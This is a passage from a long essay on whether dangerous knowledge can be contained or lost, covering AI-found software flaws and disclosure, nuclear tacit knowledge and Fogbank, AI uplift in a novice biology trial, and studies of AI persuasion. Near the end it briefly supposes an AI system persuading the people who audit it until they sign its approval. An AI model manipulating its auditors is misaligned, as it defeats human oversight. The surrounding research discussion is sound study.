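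The gap between a third and RAND's 0.87 per cent does not show a fortyfold increase. Bagnall was giving an impression of one project, without a time period, and maintainers overwhelmed by duplicates are more likely to write about them. RAND's collection also consisted of flaws that skilled professionals had thought worth keeping. The three accounts do agree that, for flaws that AI tools can find in popular open-source code, the 90-day period no longer guarantees a head start.

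Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, went further and said that flaws found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that the kernel's private security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in two years. The project now tells people to treat such flaws as public and send them straight to the developers responsible. Bagnall still sees a reason for some secrecy. Language models make it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, so it has become more important for everyone to install the fix at the same time.

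So far, the people rediscovering these flaws seem to be mostly defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help and confirmed attacks on only 14 of them in the first half of 2026, about the same proportion as for other vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues likewise found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. But these figures cover only disclosed flaws, and attackers have no reason to disclose the ones they find.

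### When rivals use the same AI systems

The waiting-time model treats the groups as independent, which poorly describes rivals who all rent the same AI system. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* reports that Torvalds complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

Suppose that each AI system has a 30 per cent chance of being able to make a particular discovery. If five rivals use the same system, all five can make it or none can. A group that succeeds should expect the others to follow as soon as they ask a similar question, but in the other 70 per cent of cases nobody succeeds until a better system comes along. If the five used different systems with unrelated abilities, the chance that at least one could make the discovery would be 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent, and a successful group would face a 76 per cent chance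 that at least one of the other four could make it too. Sharing a system thus speeds up rediscovery when the system can make the discovery, but delays the first discovery when it can't.

Real systems seem to overlap only partly in what they find. The security firm Echo gave three models the same open-source code and instructions, and had 121 potential issues after removing errors and repeats. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that one issue was found by all three models, 20 by two, and 100 by only one. The three models' lists had 143 entries in total, of which 43, or 30 per cent, also appeared on another model's list.

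The true overlap is probably higher. Echo ran each model only once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, and the same model finds different flaws on different runs. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ten small, cheap models and 95 flaws that an AI system had already discovered. On average, a single run found 68 per cent of what the same model found in four runs. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws over four runs, and all ten models together found 85. With one version of the instructions, every model found the same 21 flaws, most of them in web applications, and every model missed the same 11, nine of which were in C code.

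These results overstate how easily an outsider could find the flaws again. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, the company whose system made the original discoveries, and they told the models which files to examine. Even with that help, GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected partners, in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. A company with a much stronger system may therefore have some discoveries to itself for a while.

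That period ends when others get an equally capable system. The company loses control, at the latest, when an equally capable open-weight model is released, because anyone can download and run it. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and fix real vulnerabilities without human help, and that open-weight models matched them in finding and confirming within months. They rated how much of the work a system could do alone, not how many flaws it found. In Echo's test, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had nine findings that passed automated checks, compared with 25 for Claude Mythos 5.1 and eight for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3's three searches cost about $22, while Mythos's cost $303.

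So restricting a frontier model seems to delay the spread of its abilities in this field by months. While the restriction holds, only a handful of groups have the ability, and one group's restraint can matter. Afterwards, the relevant row of the table is the one for 100 groups, or one for even more.

### When "someone else will do it" is a good argument

Researchers who want to publish something dangerous often say that someone else will do it anyway. This is likely to be true when many capable groups are looking, all can see why the result matters, and they use similar tools. A flaw that a public AI system finds in the Linux kernel meets all these conditions. Keeping it secret protects nobody, so the finder should report it at once, ideally with a fix.

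The argument that someone else would make the discovery anyway is usually wrong for ordinary research. By Clancy's figures, no one else would have written most papers within 20 years. The argument is also weak when the result depends on an unusual combination of skills, or when few people suspect there is anything to find. People who make it should be able to name the other groups and say roughly how far along they are. Their career or product often depends on the answer, which is a reason to ask them for these details.

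Even when someone else is certain to make the same discovery, the date matters. In the example with five groups, a group that keeps a finished result secret gains an average of 2.5 years before another group finds it, which is enough time to complete many protective projects. If research runs ten times faster, the group gains three months, which might be enough for a software fix but not for a vaccine trial.

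The argument is also misleading when everyone uses it. Each of the five groups can truthfully say that its own abstention would delay the discovery by only six months. But a second group's abstention would add another ten months, a third's 20 months and a fourth's five years. If the fifth also abstains, the discovery does not happen. Each extra participant in an agreement adds more delay than the last, so the short delay one group can achieve alone is a reason to seek an agreement. Some technologies that several countries could have developed went undeveloped for decades, which would be hard to explain if somebody always went ahead.

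A more careful version of the argument is that if cautious groups withdraw, a reckless one is more likely to make the discovery first. This is sometimes a good reason to do the research. The designers of DES, for example, used differential cryptanalysis to harden their cipher before anyone published the technique. It is a much weaker reason to publish, because making the discovery gives a cautious group a head start on protection, which it loses by telling everyone else.

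## Knowledge that was lost, abandoned or suppressed

Bostrom's claim that we cannot un-invent technologies depends on knowledge outliving the people who have it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, doubted that this holds for nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that if countries stopped designing the weapons and the designers died without training successors, the weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense".

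They expected textbook nuclear physics to survive, short of a social catastrophe, because so many people and libraries hold it. But building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which dies with the people who have it unless they pass it on. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, compared it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do and few can explain. After a gap of perhaps two generations, engineers would still have the diagrams but would have to relearn how to turn them into a weapon, which might be no easier than it was the first time.

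### How much of the bomb is unwritten

The physicists who planned the first bomb badly underestimated the practical work. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium, but many were solving engineering problems that the physicists had thought trivial.

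MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but gave up. In the late 1980s the United States had between 50 and 70 experienced designers.

Many of these people had a reason to exaggerate, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the claim that only tests can teach judgement is an argument against a ban. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had more reason to trust their programs.

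Countries that tried to copy a bomb provide a better test. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, and after the war they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. Britain still took five years to build a bomb, longer than the Manhattan Project had taken, and had to change the design. In 1944, British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all their atomic research, but by 1952 they had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, even with Klaus Fuchs's detailed description of it. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it.

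Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi scientists had searched the published literature thoroughly and bought specialised equipment from Western companies. They still had no nuclear bomb, and a lack of skilled people was one of the main reasons.

Britain, the Soviet Union and Pakistan still got their bombs eventually. The first tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against their argument. Nobody can say how many of those years were spent acquiring skill, because each country also had to produce its own fissile material, and some spent more money and effort than others. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He values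 the delay because it gives other governments time to notice and respond.

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their argument in similar ways. Engineers rebuilding the bomb would know that it could be done, just as a child who has seen an older sister ride a bicycle knows it is possible even after falling off. They could also borrow skills from the nuclear power industry. Nobody can rule out that a crude weapon would need much less skill than the sophisticated ones governments have built.

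Uninvention, as they call it, is therefore closer to a long delay. That delay could still matter a great deal after disarmament, because inspectors would have years to catch a country rebuilding its weapons. It also weakens the idea that disarmed countries could deter one another by being able to rearm quickly. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes the arms control specialist Christopher Ford, who warns that it can be "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long absence.

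### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how far someone could get with explicit knowledge alone. It recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and gave them only unclassified information. According to declassified documents quoted in Nautilus, the aim was to see whether they "could produce a credible weapon design" that would give a small nation some influence abroad. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, the physicists had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

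This counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about design. If beginners could design a basic weapon on paper from public sources, that ability would not be lost when experienced designers retired. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves noted reports of undergraduates who drafted roughly feasible designs from open documents, and they accepted that judgement probably matters less for simple weapons than for advanced ones.

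But the Livermore physicists never had to build anything. The British team knew what the finished bomb should look like, and spent most of its five years making materials and parts. So the experiment mainly shows that the barrier lies in manufacturing. A world that gave up nuclear weapons could expect to lose the skills to make them, but not the principles or a rough design.

### Fogbank

The United States lost one of those workshop skills by accident. In the 1980s the government made a classified material codenamed Fogbank for the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry on Trident missiles. In 2000 it decided to make more to refurbish the warheads. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, had lost virtually all its knowledge of the material, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Congressional auditors found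 that the agency "had kept few records of the process" and that almost all the expert staff had retired or left, according to Fox News.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that engineers at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tried for several years to reproduce Fogbank and could not. *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles* (Edwards, 2009) put the cost of the repair at $69 million and the delay to the warheads at a year or more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008.

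Los Alamos published an account of the recovery, "Lost Knowledge Regained". According to the summary in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, the original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the new process removed. The people who first made the material did not know it depended on the impurity, so even good records and a full set of retired experts might not have been enough to reproduce it.

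People disagree about how serious the episode was. An NNSA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that his department had not lost its crucial skills. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the auditors' findings pointed at least as much to poor planning and management. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes new warheads, complains that officials used the loss to argue for designing them, when they only needed to give the material some priority.

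On either reading, a rich government with a working weapons industry lost the process for making Fogbank after little more than a decade without using it, and recovered it with a serious effort. A country that had closed its laboratories would have found recovery harder. Fogbank was also one material among thousands of parts, and its makers still had examples of the finished product.

The laboratories now work to avoid such losses. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the end of tests might lead to accidental uninvention as experienced designers retired. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, described how they tried to use simulations to train a new generation "to maintain devices they cannot test". Senior managers told him that experiments and computing could build and test judgement as explosions once had, but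 the physicists Ray Kidder and Richard Garwin dispute this, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its weapons magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares knowledge. A government that wants to keep a skill can usually pay to do so, so losses like Fogbank are most likely when nobody notices that a skill is at risk.

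### Tasmania and the size of a population

The best-known theory of how skills die out concerns the Aboriginal people of Tasmania. Rising seas cut their island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians' ancestors made bone tools and ate fish, but stopped doing both between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago.

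In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that isolation had made the population too small to keep its more difficult skills. In his model, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but they vary, and now and then somebody improves on it. Let α be how far a typical copy falls short, β how widely the copies vary, and N the number of learners. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

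−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

A larger population produces more lucky copies, and the next generation learns from the best of them. Below a critical population of e^(α/β − 0.577), improvements are too rare to make up for the errors, and the skill declines. The critical population is about 1,670 for a skill whose α is eight times its β, and about 4,550 for a harder skill whose α is nine times its β. An isolated population of 4,000, a common estimate for Tasmania, would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

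Critics doubt that this happened in Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment, especially the risk of failing to find food, than on population size. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals, shellfish and wallabies were better food in a cool climate. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues added that hunter-gatherers learn mostly from their parents and other relatives, whereas in Henrich's model everyone copies the best performer on the island. They also found little archaeological evidence for a link between population size and complex technology.

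If the critics are right, Tasmanians abandoned tools they no longer needed, but the model is still useful for thinking about small groups of specialists. In the model, 60 weapons designers who learned by copying alone could sustain only skills whose α is less than about 4.7 times β, compared with 8.9 times for a population of 4,000. Real designers have also used records, computers and, until 1992, tests to correct their mistakes, which is how so few people have kept such a difficult skill.

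Secrecy can leave too few specialists to keep knowledge alive. From the seventh century the Byzantine navy used an incendiary weapon known as Greek fire, and the emperors let very few people know how to make it. In the tenth century Constantine VII told his son never to give it to foreigners. So few people knew the method that it was eventually lost, and the defenders do not seem to have used the weapon when crusaders captured Constantinople in 1204. Modern scholars have built a plausible working version, but they cannot be sure that it matches the original. MacKenzie makes the same point about archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age tools, since they can produce similar tools but can't tell whether their methods match those of the original makers.

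Greek fire shows that suppressing knowledge can lead to its loss, but not that the loss protects people for long. Other incendiaries remained available, and gunpowder weapons later did far more damage.

### Technologies that people gave up

Most technologies that societies have abandoned were never lost. Teller proposed using hydrogen bombs to dig harbours, and the physicist Freeman Dyson worked on a rocket propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. Both ideas are easy to look up, but nobody is building either. As a writer for Common Dreams puts it, "Crappy ideas don't have to be forgotten in order to be abandoned." Because the knowledge remains available, someone may later decide to use it.

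Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected cases in which governments and scientists gave up technologies that they could probably have developed. The largest group concerns nuclear weapons. By his count, countries have started between 31 and 38 programmes to build them. Only ten countries, including South Africa, have built a weapon, so at least two thirds of the programmes ended without one. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but neither adopted them as regular weapons. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds to increase rainfall over enemy supply routes. In 1977 governments agreed a treaty that bans the hostile use of such techniques.

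These cases weaken the argument that somebody always goes ahead, but the danger of the technology was seldom the only reason for giving it up. Some governments gave up nuclear weapons because an ally promised to protect them, because the weapons cost too much or because a new regime wanted better relations abroad. Radiological weapons were awkward to handle and less effective than nuclear weapons, and weather modification was unreliable. The record is therefore a weaker guide to whether people would give up technologies that are cheap, reliable and very useful in war.

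Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up a useful weapon, but historians have rejected much of the account that the American writer Noel Perrin gave in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Perrin wrote that Japanese armies used firearms on a large scale in the sixteenth century and then went back to the sword under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603. The shoguns did license gunmakers and restrict who could own guns, but they never abolished guns. Regional lords kept them in their armouries, and the historian David Howell has shown that villagers also had large numbers of them, which they used to drive boars and deer away from their crops.

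Japan fell behind Europe in gun technology, but it had been at peace for two centuries and had little need of better weapons. When Western warships arrived in the 1850s, its rulers rearmed within a few years. Japan had restrained its use of guns under unusual conditions, but it never lost the knowledge of them. The restraint lasted only as long as the country faced no powerful enemy.

In *No True Scotland*, part of a 2026 series on how differently technology could have developed, Maas argues against ignoring premodern societies. Sailors in the Marshall Islands, for example, navigated with charts made of sticks, and Cahokia, a city in North America, had a complex, hierarchical society without writing. People who believe technology follows one path can reply that only modern industrial economies count, because competition drives them all in the same direction. Maas answers that historians disagree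 about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say which earlier inventions were essential to it.

He also points out that the surviving record is biased. In the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar. They burned down, and no one is sure what they looked like. Wooden monuments are often left out of history books that include stone ones. If the record is biased in this way, people have probably lost more knowledge than it shows.

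This makes it plausible that technology could have developed in many different ways. It is weaker evidence that a modern society could forgo a particular weapon, because Cahokia had no rivals with writing. Societies tend to want a technology when they can see the advantage it gives a neighbour, as when guns spread through sixteenth-century Japan.

Abandoned knowledge can be lost if it goes unused for long enough. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a country makes disarmament harder to reverse by dismantling everything that supported the weapons, including the materials, the institutions, the practical skills and the ideas that made the weapons seem valuable. On this view, disarmament remains easier to reverse if a state scraps its warheads but keeps employing the people who design them.

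### Whether AI removes the conditions for loss

Knowledge is most likely to disappear when few people have it, much of it is unwritten, nobody uses it and the records are poor. Greek fire and Fogbank met most of these conditions, while nuclear physics meets none of them.

AI systems make knowledge harder to lose or suppress in three ways. When a company publishes an open-weight model, thousands of copies spread, and no one can recall them. A model keeps its abilities through thirty years of disuse, provided that somebody still has a computer that can run it. AI can also search old reports that no person has time to read, which makes poor records more useful.

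Unwritten skill is harder to judge, because a language model learns mostly from what people have written down. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a model can replace a teacher. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks. The five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use a language model. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters turned off.

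Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, so the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. They calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results slightly favour AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 69 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could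 have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, which is a reason to give it less weight.

The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and beginners could not tell. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it raised their estimate of how much it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

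YouTube's popularity matters for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument because skills that seemed to pass only from person to person may be easier to store than people assumed in 1995. Biologists had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it in eight weeks. Filming a skill does not put it into words, but it lets strangers learn some of it without meeting the expert.

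The trial cannot show how AI affects this barrier now, because much stronger models have appeared since mid-2025. Some can operate laboratory equipment, which Hong and colleagues did not test. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to join the steps together, so a real project would have been harder. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

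Equipment may reduce the need for skilled people more than advice does. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA that at first required a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that anyone with a little training can use. An automated laboratory can do the same for many skills at once, and it can log every temperature and quantity. If Oak Ridge had made Fogbank that way in the 1980s, engineers could have repeated the process exactly. They would still have missed the impurity if they had bought a purer ingredient, unless someone had recorded what was in the old one.

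Automation could also make some knowledge easier to lose. If chemists leave the practical work to robots, their skills will fade. A discovery that exists only in one company's unreleased model is held in fewer places than knowledge of how to build the atomic bomb ever was, and the company could quickly delete it. Being easier to lose would be an advantage for hazardous knowledge, but only until somebody publishes the result, releases the model or trains another one that can find the same thing.

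## Ideas that change the people who are deliberating

People cannot choose to forget an idea they have heard, whereas a company can delete a discovery that exists only in its unreleased model. The idea may affect every later judgement they make, including whether they should have heard it. Its effects can be irreversible even if it helps nobody build anything, because afterwards fewer people can consider the question as they would have before.

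There are three ways that ideas can change the people who are deliberating. People may fail to disregard something they know. An experience or conviction may change the values they use to assess that same experience or conviction. The order in which they encounter arguments may determine which conclusion they reach.

### Trying to ignore what one knows

Courts have the most practice at asking people to disregard information. The law excludes some evidence because it is likely to mislead, and some because using it would damage something else, such as the trust between lawyers and their clients. If jurors hear excluded evidence anyway, the judge tells them to ignore it.

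In a 2006 meta-analysis, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, the psychologist Nancy Steblay and her colleagues combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence made verdicts more likely to favor the side it supported, even after a judge had told jurors to ignore it. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes their description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". Stetson University (2025) lists several explanations, including that people resist being told what not to do and that judges' instructions are often hard to understand.

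Judges have more training and more reason to respect the rules. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested 265 sitting American judges at five conferences. The judges decided cases from short descriptions, some of which included information that the law required them to disregard. Where the judges first had to rule on admissibility, the table counts only those who excluded the information. The row about the police search counts all the judges, because the ruling itself was the decision being tested.

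| Information | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it and had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|
| Injured plaintiff asked for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award $1.4 million | $612,000 |
| Injured plaintiff asked for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award $808,000 | $2.2 million |
| Plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer, which undermined his claim | 56% ruled for him | 29% |
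| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49% convicted | 20% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award $778,000 | $685,000 |
| What a defendant revealed under a promise that prosecutors would not use it | Average sentence 78 months | 86 months |
| What the police found in a search | 24% thought the search justified | 28% |
| Confession taken after police refused the suspect a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

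The information affected rulings in the first six rows, although the result for the fraud convictions was only marginally significant. In the last two rows, the judges seem to have disregarded the information, but these tests could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that the test about the police search had an 87 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting one of 10 points.

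The judges may have been able to ignore the information but chosen not to because they wanted a just result. Wistrich and colleagues think this is unlikely, since it would not explain why judges gave more to a plaintiff who had demanded $10 million and less to one who had demanded $175,000. They also noticed that judges ignored information mainly in decisions that a higher court was likely to review, but they did not have enough data to test whether the prospect of review was the reason. The cases were also hypothetical, and a judge in a real trial would know much more about the dispute.

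Some information is easier to ignore. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) report experiments in which jurors disregarded ordinary inadmissible evidence but not unusual evidence. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people ignore information more easily when it is dull, when they can decide soundly without it, and above all when it has been discredited. A true and important idea is therefore about the hardest thing to ignore, and nobody can honestly discredit it.

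### When the values themselves change

A judge who has heard the plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer still wants a fair verdict, so another judge who has not heard it can take over and apply the same standard. This doesn't work when an idea or an experience has changed the standard a person judges by.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed this problem in her 2006 essay *Big Decisions*. By this she means decisions that change the person who makes them and cannot be reversed, such as whether to have a child. She tells of a man who hesitated to become a father because his friends had become bores after having children. He eventually had a child, became as boring as he had feared, and was happy with the outcome.

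In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul adds that people may be unable to foresee what such a change would be like. In her best-known example, you have a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done so say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand it. You can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and becoming one would also change what you care about. Paul suggests that, since you can't choose by comparing how good the two lives would be for you, the choice depends partly on whether you want to discover who you would become.

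The friends' testimony is hard to use because, although they have experience you lack, they judge it by values the experience gave them. Asking people who have stayed human does not help either, since they have not experienced the life they are rejecting. The same difficulty arises when a society asks whether a change in its morals was an improvement.

Most ideas are less powerful than this. People can usually understand a creed without adopting it, as historians of fascism do, and conversion probably depends more on friends, institutions and years of practice than on hearing a single argument. Ullmann-Margalit also describes drifting, in which people take many small steps without facing the large decision those steps add up to. A society could change its values this way without anyone proposing the change.

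Bostrom counts ideologies, concepts and memes among the possible black balls because he defines technology to include any idea or procedure people can use to achieve something. An ideology could also make existing weapons more dangerous by changing who wants to use them. The added danger would be small unless the ideology converted a great many people, because on Bostrom's assumptions Type-1 risk rises slowly with the number of would-be destroyers. No known ideology has persuaded millions of people to seek the end of civilization.

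### When the order of arguments decides the conclusion

People who hope to settle moral questions by careful thought usually assume that the thinking would lead to a particular answer. Joe Carlsmith examines this assumption in his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. He considers the view that what is valuable for you depends on what an idealized version of you would value, such as one who knew all the relevant facts and had reflected for a very long time. But there are many ways to idealize a person. Two versions of you who read the same arguments in different orders might end up with different values, and your present values may not determine which of the two to trust.

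Probability theory provides a test. An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts with a degree of belief and revises it by the rules of probability whenever evidence arrives. In terms of odds, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, and a product does not depend on the order in which one multiplies. Suppose someone begins at even odds on a claim. Argument A makes the claim three times as likely relative to its denial, and argument B halves the odds. The final odds are 1 × 3 × ½, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60 per cent. Starting with B gives the same answer. (If the arguments overlap, the factor for the second must allow for what the first has already shown, but the final result is still the same in either order.)

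Now suppose the person discounts whatever challenges his current opinion. If he hears A first, he lets B cut the odds by only a quarter and ends at 69 per cent. If he hears B first, he lets A only double the odds and ends at 50 per cent, although he has heard the same arguments. So when the order of the arguments changes a person's conclusion, either he has updated wrongly or his values have changed along the way.

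The test works only if people hear all the arguments. Someone who follows the rules of probability but stops listening once he is 75 per cent sure will stop after A if he hears it first. If he hears B first, he will continue and end at 60 per cent. People nearly always stop reflecting before they have considered every argument, so order can matter even when nobody reasons badly. The test also treats arguments as evidence, but an ideal reasoner would already have worked out every argument that follows from what he knows. Real people have not, and it is less clear how they should revise their beliefs when they meet a proof or a thought experiment than when they meet ordinary evidence.

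The test also cannot distinguish a corrupted judgement from a moral insight. A person who hears about the suffering of slaves before he hears the economic defence of slavery may never take the defence seriously. His view is right, even though it depends on the order in which he heard the two. Because order can affect people's conclusions, proposals that humanity should spend a long period reflecting before it makes irreversible choices need some account of who decides what people read and in what order.

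Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a related worry in his 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. He notes that machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Even an AI system that was trying to help people work out their values might produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people might deliberately use AI to produce such arguments.

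### How persuasive AI is, and for how long

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI persuasion. Its four experiments, run mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human or AI persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

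Some of the human opponents had reached the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them. The best opponents could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | How much further AI moved people |
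|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement over their first attempt was not statistically significant. The gap between the AI and the debaters closed completely when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

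The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of his claims that were wrong. An ideal reasoner would not respond to evidence this way. The study did not vary the order of arguments, but it suggests that a fast and prolific advocate can win by making more claims.

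In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment showed no detectable effect of either AI or human persuasion. The researchers had registered their plans in advance for the experiments but not for this follow-up.

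These results are therefore poor evidence that AI can change people permanently. One conversation with a stranger changed opinions on policy, which may be much easier to change than values, and most of the change disappeared within a year. A small effect remained, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would increase it. The participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers warn that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently. Stronger models have also appeared since the experiments ended in May 2026.

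Hackenburg and colleagues mention a case in which even a temporary effect would matter. An AI system could influence the people who audit it, and the effect would only have to last until they signed the approval. The same applies to a voter or minister making an irreversible decision, which would stand even if the change of mind faded.

### Whether learning the truth can be an injury

Many people will feel that it is wrong to treat exposure to a truth as damage. The statistician I. J. Good gave this feeling a precise form in 1967, when he proved that someone who maximises expected value and updates correctly can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. At worst, the evidence leaves their choice unchanged.

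Exceptions can arise where the theorem's assumptions fail. It assumes that the person updates correctly, which the jurors and the British participants did not always do, and that his values stay the same, which Ullmann-Margalit's father could not promise. It also applies only to one person deciding alone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning the number of rounds ends cooperation because the other player learns it too. Outside these exceptions, the case for keeping others from learning something is weak.

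Some of the judges' supposed failures probably made their beliefs more accurate. The plaintiff in the contract case claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit, but on the privileged recording he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for it. The judges who heard this and ruled against him were probably closer to the truth than the judges who never heard it, though they failed to protect lawyers' conversations with their clients. The $10 million demand is a clearer example of distortion, because it almost tripled the award and was weak evidence of how badly the plaintiff had been hurt.

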